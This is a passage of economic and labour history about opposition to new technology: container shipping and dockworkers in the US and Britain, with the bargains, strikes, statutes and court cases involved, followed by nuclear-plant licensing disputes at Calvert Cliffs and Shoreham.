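Other conditions favoured France. It had long, straight and well-kept main roads. British travellers had a dense railway network for long journeys, and wealthy families already kept horses and carriages for short ones. In the mid-1890s many of the British engineers and investors best placed to make cars were busy with a bicycle boom. Lawson, one of the leading campaigners against the old law, also hindered the British industry by buying up as many patents as possible and demanding royalties from other manufacturers.

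The case against the Acts is stronger for the years before the petrol engine. An inventor with a light steam carriage in the 1860s or 1870s could not have sold it for ordinary use, so some in Britain may never have tried to build one. But British builders would probably have found only a small market even if Parliament had left the limit at ten miles an hour. In France, Amédée Bollée built steam carriages from 1873, and although some worked well, he sold very few. France had no large trade in passenger steamers before petrol cars arrived.

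The acts could have delayed petrol cars in Britain by at most a little under six years, the time between the first regular sales in France and the reform. The delay was probably shorter, perhaps two to four years, because hardly anyone in Britain tried to import or build a car before 1895, and Parliament changed the law within about a year of the first serious campaign.

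## Buying consent: containers and American dockworkers

In 1960 American shipping companies paid dockworkers on the Pacific coast to give up work rules that hindered new machines, whereas the road-engine bargain of 1865 had involved no payment to opponents. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts fought over each change with strikes and lawsuits, but containers spread there at about the same time as on the Pacific coast.

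### Loading a ship by hand

Before the 1950s, American dockworkers, known as longshoremen, moved most cargo piece by piece. Men on the dock stacked sacks, barrels and crates into a load, a winch lifted it into the hold, and other men unpacked and stowed it. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Pacific longshoremen had struck repeatedly to keep each load below 2,100 pounds. Crews of eight were normal even where two to four men could do the job, so four often worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

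Containerisation, the move from loading cargo piece by piece to loading it in standard steel boxes, began in earnest in April 1956, when Malcolm McLean's ship *Ideal X* left Port Newark for Houston with containers on its deck. According to Rosenstein (2000), in *The Rise of Maritime Containerization in the Port of Oakland*, unloading a ship had taken three teams of 26 longshoremen over a week, but eight men could now do it, often in a single eight-hour shift. If the older job took seven eight-hour days, labour on the dock fell from 4,368 hours to 64. Some of that work had only moved, because workers still had to pack and unpack the boxes. The cost of handling cargo fell by less, to under a sixth of its earlier level.

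### What the Pacific union sold

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, controlled the Pacific docks. In 1957 its leaders decided to explore selling the work rules. They thought they could not hold off machines indefinitely, and trucks and railways were already taking coastal cargo from ships. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, adds that they feared the government would impose worse terms.

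The employers paid $1.5 million into a fund under a trial deal in 1959. On 18 October 1960 the two sides agreed on the full deal, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). It gave employers the right to change work methods and use labour-saving devices. The table shows the main changes.

| | Before | From October 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a load | 2,100 pounds | Old limit only where the work had not changed; otherwise the employer decided, within safe limits |
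| Men in the hold | Usually 8 | At least 4 with machines, 6 for unloading by hand, 8 for loading by hand |
| Cargo arriving on pallets | Longshoremen often had to restack it on the dock | No restacking unless the employer ordered it |
| Crew for a new method | Union rules could block a smaller crew | The employer could set the crew size while a dispute went to arbitration |

An employer who kept loading by hand still needed eight men in the hold, although they could no longer take turns resting. The big savings went to employers who brought in machinery.

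The union kept a ban on "speed up", defined as a heavier burden on the individual worker. Higher output from machines or from dropping old rules did not count as speed-up. Longshoremen had to keep working during disputes, except those over genuine dangers, and the union promised that health and safety would "not be used as a gimmick".

### What the employers paid

The employers agreed to add $5 million a year to the fund for five and a half years, bringing the total to $29 million. According to Keesling, $3 million of each year's payment was for retirement, death and similar benefits, and $2 million was for a wage guarantee. For each day that a union local stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of the annual payment.

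Men over 62 could retire early with $7,920. That was about what employers then paid, in wages and benefits, for 1,900 hours of longshore work, roughly a year's worth. The two sides could also make early retirement compulsory.

The wage guarantee, which the parties later set at 35 hours a week, covered work lost to new methods but not work lost to a fall in trade. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and average hours never fell below 35. In 1966 the guarantee fund held $13 million unused, and the union arranged to share it out at about $1,200 a man.

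The October 1960 agreement promised pay if work ran short, but benefits would shrink if the fund ran low. It did not ban layoffs, though people often describe it that way. British dockworkers had a stronger promise, in statute. The ILWU's main protection was its hiring hall, which shared out the available work, so a shortage would cut many men's hours rather than put a few out of work.

Only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks qualified for the fund. Partly registered longshoremen (known as B men), casual workers and anyone who registered later got nothing from it, although they all had to work under the new rules.

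More than a third of the members voted against the deal. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, objected that one generation had no right to sell working conditions it had inherited from another. Dockworkers called the heavier slings "Bridges loads".

The agreement was a bargain for the employers. Carlsson puts their savings at about $200 million by 1966, and Keesling cites an estimate of $120 million for their net gain. The two sides renewed the agreement that year for another $34.5 million. They raised the retirement payment to $13,000, less $83.33 for every month a man stayed on after qualifying, up to a maximum reduction of $3,000. They also dropped the wage guarantee.

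### The law behind the bargain

American law made the 1960 bargain much harder to evade than the Nottingham hosiers' voluntary agreements of 1811. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 required employers to bargain with a union that most of their workers had chosen, and in 1938 the board that enforced the Act treated all Pacific coast longshoremen as one group. From 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act let either side sue in federal court over a broken contract. In June 1960 the Supreme Court told judges to enforce most arbitrators' rulings without reopening the dispute. An employer who paid into the fund for years could therefore expect the courts to hold the union to its side of the bargain.

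Tax law mattered too. The employers insisted on assurances that they could deduct their payments from taxable income, and without those assurances, the two sides would have had to renegotiate. For a company paying the federal rate of 52%, deducting a $5 million payment reduced its after-tax cost to $2.4 million.

The Taft-Hartley Act also gave the president a way to suspend a strike that threatened national health or safety. The president first appoints a board of inquiry to report on the dispute. The attorney general can then ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the strikers back to work for up to 80 days, and people who disobey it can be punished. During that time, talks continue and the strikers vote on the employers' last offer. If they reject it, they can walk out again.

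Presidents used this power in six Atlantic dock disputes between 1953 and 1968. In at least four of them, the longshoremen struck again after the injunction expired. The injunctions gave shippers time to move their goods but could not make the union accept smaller crews.

### The Atlantic path

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, at first demanded full crews even for containers. New York employers won the right to use containers in 1959. In 1960, an arbitrator required shipping lines to pay a royalty of up to $1 a ton in return, on containers that ILA members had not packed or unpacked. Later contracts added similar royalties in 1971 and 1977. All three remain in the *Master Contract* that the ILA signed in 2025 with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers. Together they come to $45 on a container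 holding 15 tons. The rate has stayed at $1 a ton since 1960, and inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value.

Crew size took longer to settle. New York gangs had 20 men, and the employers wanted fewer. After a strike in 1962 and another that began in 1964, the union agreed to cut the gang to 17 by 1967. In return, regular longshoremen got a guaranteed annual income, at first 1,600 hours' pay. After the strike of 1968–69, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

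The Pacific coast agreement had mostly paid older men to leave, but the Atlantic guarantee gave displaced men a reason to stay on the rolls. The guarantee was expensive, and Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, found that a tax on containers was still paying for it in New York in 2005.

### Who packs the box

The 1968–69 settlement also gave the ILA a claim to container-packing work. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA*, longshoremen could insist on unpacking and repacking a container at the pier if anyone except the cargo owner's own employees had packed it within 50 miles of the port. A shipping line that refused them the work paid $1,000 into a union welfare fund. The rule mainly affected consolidators, firms that fill one container with small shipments from several customers.

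Consolidators and truckers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which ruled that the union was illegally trying to take other people's work. In 1980 the Supreme Court disagreed with the board's reasoning and told it to consider what work longshoremen had traditionally done and whether the rule was meant to preserve that work. The board then upheld most of the rule but made exceptions for some truckers and warehouses. In 1985 the Court rejected those exceptions too, ruling that a union may bargain to keep work that a new technology has made unnecessary.

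The Federal Maritime Commission undid this victory in 1987, when it struck down the 50-mile rules because they discriminated between shippers. An appeals court agreed the next year. The 2025 contract reprints other parts of the old packing rules but leaves out rules 1 and 2, although a penalty clause still refers to both. The right to bargain over container work survived. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear South Carolina's challenge to a lawsuit that the ILA described as enforcing its claim to such work.

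While in force, the 50-mile rule made containers less attractive to small shippers. It also gave consolidators a reason to move farther inland, which would have relocated packing work without bringing it back to the docks.

### The Pacific strike of 1971

The 1960 agreement on the Pacific coast did not cover packing containers, and by 1971 containers were taking work from the waterfront. The ILWU wanted its members to handle containers at new or expanded freight stations run by Sea-Land, McLean's company. It also wanted the wage guarantee back, without the $6 million annual limit that employers proposed.

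The union also objected to "steady men", skilled longshoremen who worked permanently for one employer, often on the new container cranes. Other longshoremen got work through the hiring hall. Steady men gave employers experienced drivers for very expensive machines but weakened the system that had shared out work since the 1930s.

The ILWU struck on 1 July 1971, its first major strike since 1948. President Richard Nixon appointed a board of inquiry on 4 October and obtained an 80-day injunction, and the dockworkers returned to work on 9 October after 100 days. The two sides did not reach a settlement, and the strike resumed on 17 January 1972. It lasted another 34 days, while Nixon asked Congress for emergency action.

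The settlement resembled the Atlantic system. Longshoremen got a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, partly financed by a tax of $1 a ton on containers packed near the port by other workers. They failed to get rid of the steady men. A federal wage-control board then cut the first year's increase from 20.9% to 14.9%.

George W. Bush was the next president to use the 80-day power on the docks, in 2002. Pacific employers had locked out the workers in a dispute partly about computerised cargo tracking.

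### Did the bargain speed up the container?

Keesling's figures for the Pacific coast combine general cargo with one-fifth of dry bulk cargo. They show the biggest gains well after 1960.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Longshore hours (million) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
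| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

Tons per hour grew by about 6% a year in the first six years and 13% a year after that. The early gains came largely from smaller crews, bigger loads and less restacking. Trade grew fast enough that longshoremen worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960. Their hours then fell by more than half as containers took over. The 1971 strike stopped the ports for months but did not visibly change this trend.

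Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. The agreement certainly removed obstacles, since a shipping line planning a Pacific service knew it could use a small crew and would not have to restack cargo on the dock.

But the Atlantic coast had container ships two years before the Pacific, without a comparable agreement. New York had settled its dispute over crew size by the time Sea-Land began regular container services to Europe in 1966. By 1971, according to a report that Rosenstein cites, containers carried essentially all suitable cargo across the North Atlantic. Large container services between America and Asia began only in 1967 and 1968, so the Pacific coast, which had the more cooperative union, started later on its main foreign route.

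From 1966 to 1972, Pacific ports put a modestly larger share of their capital spending into facilities for containers and other specialised ships than North Atlantic ports did (54% compared with 45%). The North Atlantic ports had a larger capital budget, so the gap in dollars was smaller than the percentages suggest.

San Francisco and Oakland worked under the same union contract, so the contract cannot explain why Oakland became a major container port while San Francisco's cargo trade collapsed. Oakland had room to store containers, good rail and road connections, and money for cranes. Rosenstein lists the contract among the other reasons for Oakland's rise, along with military cargo for Vietnam, growing trade with Asia, federal regulation and a federal jobs programme.

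The bargain probably brought forward the use of pallets and forklifts by several years. Its effect on containers was smaller, perhaps a year or two at most, because the shipping lines needed new ships, cranes and trade before they could use containers widely. Nearly all suitable cargo on both coasts eventually moved in containers, so neither union limited how widely they were finally used. In New York the number of registered longshoremen fell from more than 30,000 in the mid-1950s to a few thousand by the end of the century, despite the guarantee and the packing rule.

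### The 2024 strike

The ILA's next big fight was over machines that move containers. In June 2024 it called off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using automatic gates to process trucks without union labour (Steel Market Update, 2024). On 1 October its members went on strike from Maine to Texas, for the first time in decades.

President Joe Biden could have sought an 80-day injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act. He refused, saying he did not believe in the law, and publicly pressed the employers to raise their offer. The strike ended after three days with a provisional deal on pay, and the two sides put off the question of automation until January.

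They were stuck on semi-automated rail-mounted cranes, which stack containers in the yard. The crane does most of the stacking itself, and a remote operator takes over to lower a box onto a truck, so one person can look after several cranes. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) described a terminal that had nearly doubled its volume with such cranes and increased union hours by the same proportion. That is good evidence that a growing terminal can keep its workers, but some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports, which would have lost hours.

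In December President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and said the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. He had no formal power over the talks, but the contract extension ran out on 15 January, five days before his inauguration, and employers had little reason to expect help from him if the union struck again. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January. Union members approved it with nearly 99% in favor, according to Fortune (2025), and top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years.

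### What the 2025 contract allows

The contract runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, defining "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore.

Employers can introduce other technology, but they must negotiate first. After giving notice, a terminal has 120 days to reach a local agreement on staffing. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, and if it can't, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can therefore delay a machine for about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, but it cannot veto one that the contract permits. Fortune (2024) quoted a clause in the earlier contract that barred semi-automated equipment until both parties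 agreed on staffing and protections.

Employers may run new rail-mounted cranes remotely, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Existing cranes keep their current crews. The rule removes much of the saving in wages, though an employer still gains from packing more containers into the same yard. The rule should therefore slow the spread of these cranes most at terminals with plenty of land.

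A terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* welcomed the ban on the most extreme automation but warned that semi-automation still threatened jobs.

### Disputes since the contract

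The first large test came at Norfolk, Virginia, where the ILA sued the state's port authority in August 2025 over new automated rail-mounted cranes. The union said the port had installed them without consulting it. State agencies in Virginia may not bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the longshoremen. That company had accepted the master contract, but the port authority argued that the contract did not bind the authority. The union asked for a permanent injunction barring the authority from interfering with the contract.

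A federal judge dismissed the case in late February 2026. Chirls's *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reports that the dismissal rested mainly on technical grounds and that the union can file again. The decision therefore leaves open whether an employer can avoid the contract's limits when a public body buys the machines.

The Pacific coast contract still forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices, a right employers bought in 1960. Yet the Journal of Commerce (2026) found that union pressure had greatly slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach. In 2019 protesters disrupted port commission meetings over a construction permit for an automated terminal. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to stop automated port machinery from using the state's power grid, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October.

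Long Beach Container Terminal, which automated most successfully, had got the union's approval first. People at both ports told the Journal of Commerce that any other terminal would now have to do the same before asking for a permit. The Pacific contract expires on 1 July 2028, two weeks before the Olympic Games open in Los Angeles.

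## Guaranteeing jobs by statute: containers and British dockworkers

British dockworkers had job guarantees under a statutory scheme that lasted from 1947 to 1989 and that only Parliament could abolish, whereas American dockworkers' guarantees came from contracts that employers could renegotiate every few years. Containers still took over most of the British trade suited to them within ten years, but a growing share of cargo went through ports outside the scheme.

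### The scheme of 1947

Before the Second World War most British dockers were casual workers. Employers hired them for a day or half a day at a time, and those not chosen went home unpaid. In wartime the government needed the docks to run reliably, so it set up a national corporation managed jointly by employers and the dockers' union, the Transport and General Workers' Union (TGWU). *Cornish Dockers* (2016) describes how the National Dock Labour Scheme kept this structure after the war.

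Only dockers on the scheme's register could load or unload cargo at its ports, and an employer who used anyone else without approval committed a crime. Local boards kept the register, assigned men to employers and had the final say on discipline. Employers and the union had equal numbers of seats on the boards, so neither side could cut the workforce alone. A docker who reported for work and found none received attendance money and a guaranteed weekly minimum. In return, he had to turn up every day and take whatever job the board gave him.

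The scheme covered all the largest ports but left out many that handled little cargo in the 1940s. By 1989, 40 main ports in the scheme handled about 70% of national trade, and another 35 operated outside it (Hansard, 1989). The legal definition of dock work stayed the same throughout, although containers made it possible to pack a ship's cargo in a warehouse miles inland.

### The end of casual hiring

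The scheme gave dockers a basic income, but many still had a different employer from one day to the next. In 1965 a committee under the judge Lord Devlin recommended permanent jobs, and from 1967 dockers had regular employers. Men without one went onto a "temporary unattached register" at reduced pay. The register was meant for unusual cases, such as a docker returning from sick leave, but by July 1972 it held 1,650 men. The Spectator (1974) reports that a levy on port employers paid for these men.

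The first container ships had reached Britain in 1966, just before the reform. The unions banned them from the new docks at Tilbury, down the Thames from London, from January 1968 until April 1970. The number of registered dockers fell from 60,000 in 1967 to 40,000 in 1972, according to Lord Denning, a senior appeal judge quoted by Commercial Motor.

### Five men in Pentonville

In 1972 dockers picketed inland depots where other workers packed containers, and refused to handle lorries belonging to firms that used such labour. Denning noted that they did not mind manufacturers packing their own goods, but objected to hauliers and warehouses that collected other people's goods and packed them outside the port. American longshoremen objected to the same practice.

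The Conservative government's Industrial Relations Act 1971 had recently created the National Industrial Relations Court, which employers could ask to order unions or individuals to stop certain kinds of industrial action. The court fined the TGWU £55,000 for disobeying its orders about the lorries. In June 1972 the Court of Appeal cancelled the fines, ruling that the union was not responsible for what its shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, did at the ports. The ruling made the stewards themselves the obvious people to punish.

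The industrial court's first attempt to jail dockers failed that month when the Official Solicitor, a public official who reviews the cases of people jailed for contempt of court, had the order set aside before anyone carried it out. On 21 July officers arrested stewards who had ignored an injunction to stop picketing the Midland Cold Storage depot in Hackney, east London. Five men were eventually held in Pentonville Prison, according to the University of Warwick's *Five men, six days*.

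By 24 July dockers had walked out at nearly all British ports, and some workers in other industries had joined them. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, called a one-day general strike for 31 July. In a Lords debate (Hansard 1972), Lord George-Brown, a former Labour minister, warned that the wartime government and its Labour successor had also tried holding men in custody, and "both had to back out very fast". The minister replying for the government said a court could have jailed the five under the old law too.

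The five were released on 26 July because of a ruling in the lorry cases. That day the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the Court of Appeal, held the TGWU responsible for its stewards and restored the fines. It added that the 1971 Act seemed meant to be enforced mainly through action against an organisation's funds, "rather than any action against individuals". Darker, in *Shop stewards and the Law (1)*, says this remark helped to free the dockers. The Official Solicitor applied to the industrial court the same afternoon, and the court ordered their release, mainly because the union now bore the primary responsibility.

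The ruling gave the court a reason to release the men but did not oblige it to. The Lords had not considered the Midland case, and the men had neither apologised nor promised to obey. The five told the crowd outside the prison that the unions had freed them, and Reg Prentice, Labour's employment spokesman, thought most people would believe it. The strikes may well have hurried the courts, but the legal argument was genuine, and the Official Solicitor did not need a minister's permission to make it.

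All five were back on the picket line the next day. According to Hansard (1972), Midland Cold Storage dropped the case on 31 July. The injunction was supposed to create a truce while the court examined the dispute, but it had led to a national stoppage without ending the picketing.

### The settlement of 1972

A joint committee had been working on a settlement since before the arrests. Lord Aldington, from the employers' side, and Jack Jones, the head of the TGWU, chaired it. Their report came out on 24 July, while the five were in prison. It abolished the unattached register from 4 September and gave every man on it a permanent employer. If that employer went out of business, another one in the same port had to take him on. Employers could offer dockers money to leave, but could no longer make them redundant against their will.

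The dockers' delegates at first rejected the report and called an official national strike, which lasted about three weeks. Prentice blamed this on anger over the jailings and a wish for firmer promises about work at container depots. The jailings therefore probably delayed a settlement that both sides' leaders already supported.

### What the guarantee cost

The levy had spread the cost of idle men across all port employers, but under the Aldington-Jones settlement individual firms had to pay full wages to men they did not need. If one of four equal employers in a port closed, the other three each had to take on a third more men, whether or not they gained any of its business, which made another closure more likely. In Liverpool, the Mersey Docks and Harbour Company became the employer of last resort.

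The only way to remove a surplus docker was to buy him out. He could refuse and wait for a better offer, so payments rose. By 1987 the payment for a man with 15 years' service was £25,000 plus a pension, according to an official briefing filed with Norgrove (1987), *National Dock Labour Scheme*, a letter from the prime minister's private secretary.

Taxpayers bore much of the cost. Norman Fowler, the Employment Secretary, told the Commons in 1989 that they had paid more than £420 million (in 1989 prices) towards severance since the early 1970s, and another £350 million to keep certain ports open. The register shrank by about 33,000 men between 1972 and 1989, so the severance subsidy came to roughly £13,000 for each man who left, including those who simply retired. Employers paid the rest and passed some of it on to customers.

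Politicians disagreed about how much the scheme added to everyday costs. Fowler estimated that it raised labour costs by about 20%. He blamed practices such as "ghosting", in which an employer paid a registered docker to stand by while somebody else did the job. Labour's Michael Meacher put the cost at one and a half pence out of the £7 to £15 that ports charged per tonne, but that figure probably covered only the scheme's administration. He also pointed out that productivity in scheme ports had risen by 700% in twenty years. Containers saved so much labour that a port's productivity could rise even while it employed more dockers than it needed.

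### Felixstowe and the old ports

El-Sahli and Upward (2017), in *Off the Waterfront*, report that containers carried 80% of the British trade suited to them within ten years of their arrival, so the scheme is unlikely to have slowed their spread across the country much. The unions' ban at Tilbury delayed London's start by more than two years, but the scheme's rules did not require it.

The main effect was that work moved elsewhere, as in the Wiltshire woollen trade. Hansard (1987) shows the scheme ports' share of non-fuel traffic falling from 92% in 1967 to 70% twenty years later. These figures include goods that never travelled in containers.

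Felixstowe, on the Suffolk coast, was left out of the scheme in the 1940s because it was too small. In 1967 it handled 1.1 million tons of foreign cargo, compared with 35 million in London and 23 million in Liverpool. It had about 130 dockers, while the two larger ports each had more than 13,000. It opened a container terminal that year and within a few years was the country's largest container port. By about 1990 it was handling more than a million twenty-foot containers (or their equivalent) a year.

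Employers at Felixstowe could choose their own workers and did not have to take on surplus men from firms that closed. They were also lucky that their new terminal was open while the unions were keeping container ships out of Tilbury.

The older ports lost a far larger share of their jobs than of their cargo. The table uses figures from Hansard (1989). Tonnes per docker are approximate because the later cargo figures are for 1987 and the later docker counts are for spring 1989.

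| | London | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Non-oil cargo, 1970 (million tonnes) | 30.4 | 16.5 |
| Non-oil cargo, 1987 (million tonnes) | 27.7 | 8.9 |
| Registered dockers, 1970 | 16,573 | 10,449 |
| Registered dockers, 1989 | 1,739 | 1,244 |
| Tonnes per docker, 1970 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Tonnes per docker, late 1980s | 15,900 | 7,100 |

London lost 9% of its cargo but 90% of its registered dockers, so lost trade can explain few of the job losses there. It explains more in Liverpool, where cargo fell by 46%.

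London's old docks would probably have closed under any labour law. They were hard for even small ships to navigate and had poor road and rail links. Tilbury and Southampton had better sites, and both received major investment in container docks despite being in the scheme.

After Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, more of its trade went to the Continent. This also favoured ports on the south and east coasts over Liverpool, which faced the Atlantic. Dover was outside the scheme, but it would have attracted lorries anyway because it was on the shortest crossing to France.

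Comparing ports on the same coast removes some of this difficulty. In 1989 ministers pointed out that traffic at Heysham, a west-coast port outside the scheme, had more than quadrupled since 1970, while Liverpool's had nearly halved. But Heysham started small and mainly served the Irish Sea, so most of its new traffic was not ocean trade taken from Liverpool. The east coast is a better test because the scheme ports there, Hull, Goole and Grimsby, could also serve Europe. Ports outside the scheme on the east and south coasts grew much faster than those three.

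Even that comparison is flawed, because the ports outside the scheme had been left out as unimportant in the 1940s, so they tended to have fewer old docks and more room for containers. In 1987 a transport minister told the Commons it was "impossible to gauge" how far the scheme had contributed to the decline of the ports in it. Two years later, when the government was trying to abolish the scheme, ministers said without qualification that it had contributed.

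They were probably right, although nobody can say how much of the shift the scheme caused. Felixstowe was still the largest container port decades after the scheme was abolished, which suggests that it had other advantages or that shipping lines rarely go back once they have moved.

### Abolition in 1989

Labour had tried to save the scheme by widening it. The *Dock Work Regulation Act 1976* reconstituted the national board and was meant to bring more cargo work under its control, but the wider scheme never came into force.

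Margaret Thatcher's ministers wanted to end the scheme but feared a strike. In 1987 officials expected one to last for months at militant ports such as Liverpool and Hull. They were less worried about the economy, because a 1983 assessment had found that a strike was unlikely to cause serious problems for industry in its first six to eight weeks. Strikes in 1984 had also shown that much of the cargo could go through ports outside the scheme. The scheme had helped move trade to those ports, which weakened the dockers' ability to defend it.

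Fowler announced the abolition of the National Dock Labour Scheme on 6 April 1989 and published a bill the next day. The *Dock Work Act 1989* became law on 3 July. A docker with 15 years' service who lost his job before early 1991 could get £35,000, half from the government and half from his employer. The maximum then fell to £20,000 for the next 18 months.

The union did not strike while the bill was going through Parliament. Bristol Radical History Group reports that the union's leader feared the courts would rule a strike political and seize the union's assets. The national strike began a week after the Act passed and collapsed within a month. In 1972 dockers could rally to free five imprisoned men, but a threat to union funds gave them no similar cause.

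By 1992 employers had made more than 7,200 dockers redundant, about three-quarters of those registered when Fowler made his announcement. At some ports they dismissed every registered man. The statutory payments to these men came to at most about £250 million, and the government paid half.

### What happened to the dockers

El-Sahli and Upward used official records covering about 1% of the population of England and Wales to follow dockers through each census from 1971 to 2011. The records included 397 dockers, all men. They matched 361 of these dockers to 11,886 men in other manual jobs outside transport who were similar in age, marital status, qualifications, skill level, region and local unemployment.

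The table shows the gap between the dockers and the matched men, in percentage points.

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | +6.8 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.2 |
| Unemployed | −6.4 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Changed occupation in the past ten years | −24.3 | +11.2 | −9.0 | no data |

All the gaps in 1981 are statistically significant, and so is the increase in changes of occupation by 1991. The other differences could be due to chance. In 1981, while the guarantee was in force, nearly three-quarters of the dockers had jobs, compared with two-thirds of the matched men. Other port workers, who had no guarantee, showed no similar advantage. This makes it more likely that the guarantee was responsible, although they also did different jobs from the dockers.

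El-Sahli and Upward conclude that dockers did "no worse" than similar men, whose own prospects were very poor in the 1980s and 1990s. The scheme had protected dockers from compulsory redundancy for 17 years, though tens of thousands took money to leave. In an article for LSE, El-Sahli and Upward describe this protection as insulation from redundancy for almost 20 years.

The records do not include earnings, so the study does not cover pay. This is a serious gap because dockers had earned about 30% more than the average male worker in the mid-1960s. A man who found another unskilled job could have taken a large pay cut and still counted as a success in these figures.

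The results for later years are also weaker evidence than they look. The sample has so few dockers that the 1991 figure is compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer in work to 5 points more. The matched dockers were 43 on average in 1971, so they were about 61 when the guarantee ended in 1989. The study therefore shows that the scheme protected many men until they were close to retirement, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened to a docker who lost his job at 40 in 1989.

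The scheme did not protect younger men who might once have become dockers. The number of dockers fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981, and dock work took on the fewest newcomers for its size of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward compared. Between 1961 and 2011, the employment rate in districts with major ports fell by about four percentage points relative to other districts. Part of that decline may reflect the loss of factories and other local industries, which the scheme had never covered.

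## Permits, lawsuits and policing: nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power had more leverage than British dockworkers, who could not stop anyone from opening a container terminal at a port outside their scheme. No company could legally build or run a reactor without a licence, and opponents in the United States and West Germany used the licensing process to help delay reactors by years. Opponents in France had few opportunities to do this, and the government built nearly everything it had planned.

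### How an American plant got its licences

In the 1970s an American utility needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The table shows the main points at which a project could be blocked.

| Stage | Who decided | What opponents could do |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Commission staff, then a licensing board | Join the public hearing, question witnesses and appeal |
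| Water-quality certificate | Usually a state agency | Press the state to refuse it |
| Operating licence | Commission staff and, if there was a hearing, a licensing board | Ask for a second hearing, with the plant nearly finished |
| Court review of either licence | Federal appeals court | Ask judges to send the decision back |
| Emergency plan, from 1980 | NRC, with help from state and local officials | Persuade local officials not to help |

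The permit process was slow even before anyone sued. A 1975 appeals court ruling on the Bailly plant in Indiana (*515 F.2d 513*) records that the utility amended its application 16 times before an expert committee finished its safety report. The judges set aside the construction permit, but the Supreme Court reversed their decision later that year. The utility abandoned the plant in 1981, having built little beyond the foundations.

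### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970. It required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental damage a major project would do and the alternatives to it. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had maintained that it could consider only radiation, not other effects such as that of a plant's warm waste water on fish.

The Commission adopted new rules that December. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged them in a federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) found four faults:

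- Licensing boards could ignore environmental damage unless somebody at the hearing raised it.
- Nobody could raise damage other than radiation at hearings announced before March 1971, 14 months after the Act took effect.
- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, the Commission would not weigh the remaining damage against the plant's benefits.
- If a plant already had a construction permit, the Commission would not consider changing the design until the plant needed its operating licence.

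The Commission claimed that its licensing boards need not consider environmental damage that nobody had raised. The judges said this reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The Commission also argued that the country urgently needed the electricity, but the judges replied that even a real power crisis would not justify a blanket ban on raising environmental issues at hearings. The last fault especially concerned them, because altering a finished plant would cost so much that a hearing by then would be pointless. They told the Commission to consider halting construction of the affected plants while it reviewed them.

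The court left open whether Calvert Cliffs should be built. It said that judges could probably overturn such a decision on its merits only if the agency had acted arbitrarily or clearly given the environment too little weight. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* reports that after the ruling the Commission stopped licensing plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules. Calvert Cliffs began producing electricity in 1975.

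### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned to open a reactor at Shoreham, east of New York City, by 1973 for $65 million to $75 million, but it didn't get a construction permit until that year. Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy* attributes some of the delay to LILCO's decisions to enlarge the reactor and plan more plants elsewhere on Long Island. LILCO finished construction in 1984. The Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed* puts the cost at nearly $5.5 billion.

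By then opponents had a new way to block a plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required each plant to have a tested evacuation plan, and it expected local officials to take part. Federal law on nuclear safety overrides state and local law (pre-emption), so Suffolk County could not ban the reactor as unsafe, but it could refuse to help with evacuation planning. In 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that safe evacuation was impossible. The county asked the NRC to end the licensing proceedings, a request that LILCO (1983) opposed. In a White House memo, John Roberts, who later became chief justice, noted that the county was still refusing to join an emergency exercise (Roberts 1986, in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*).

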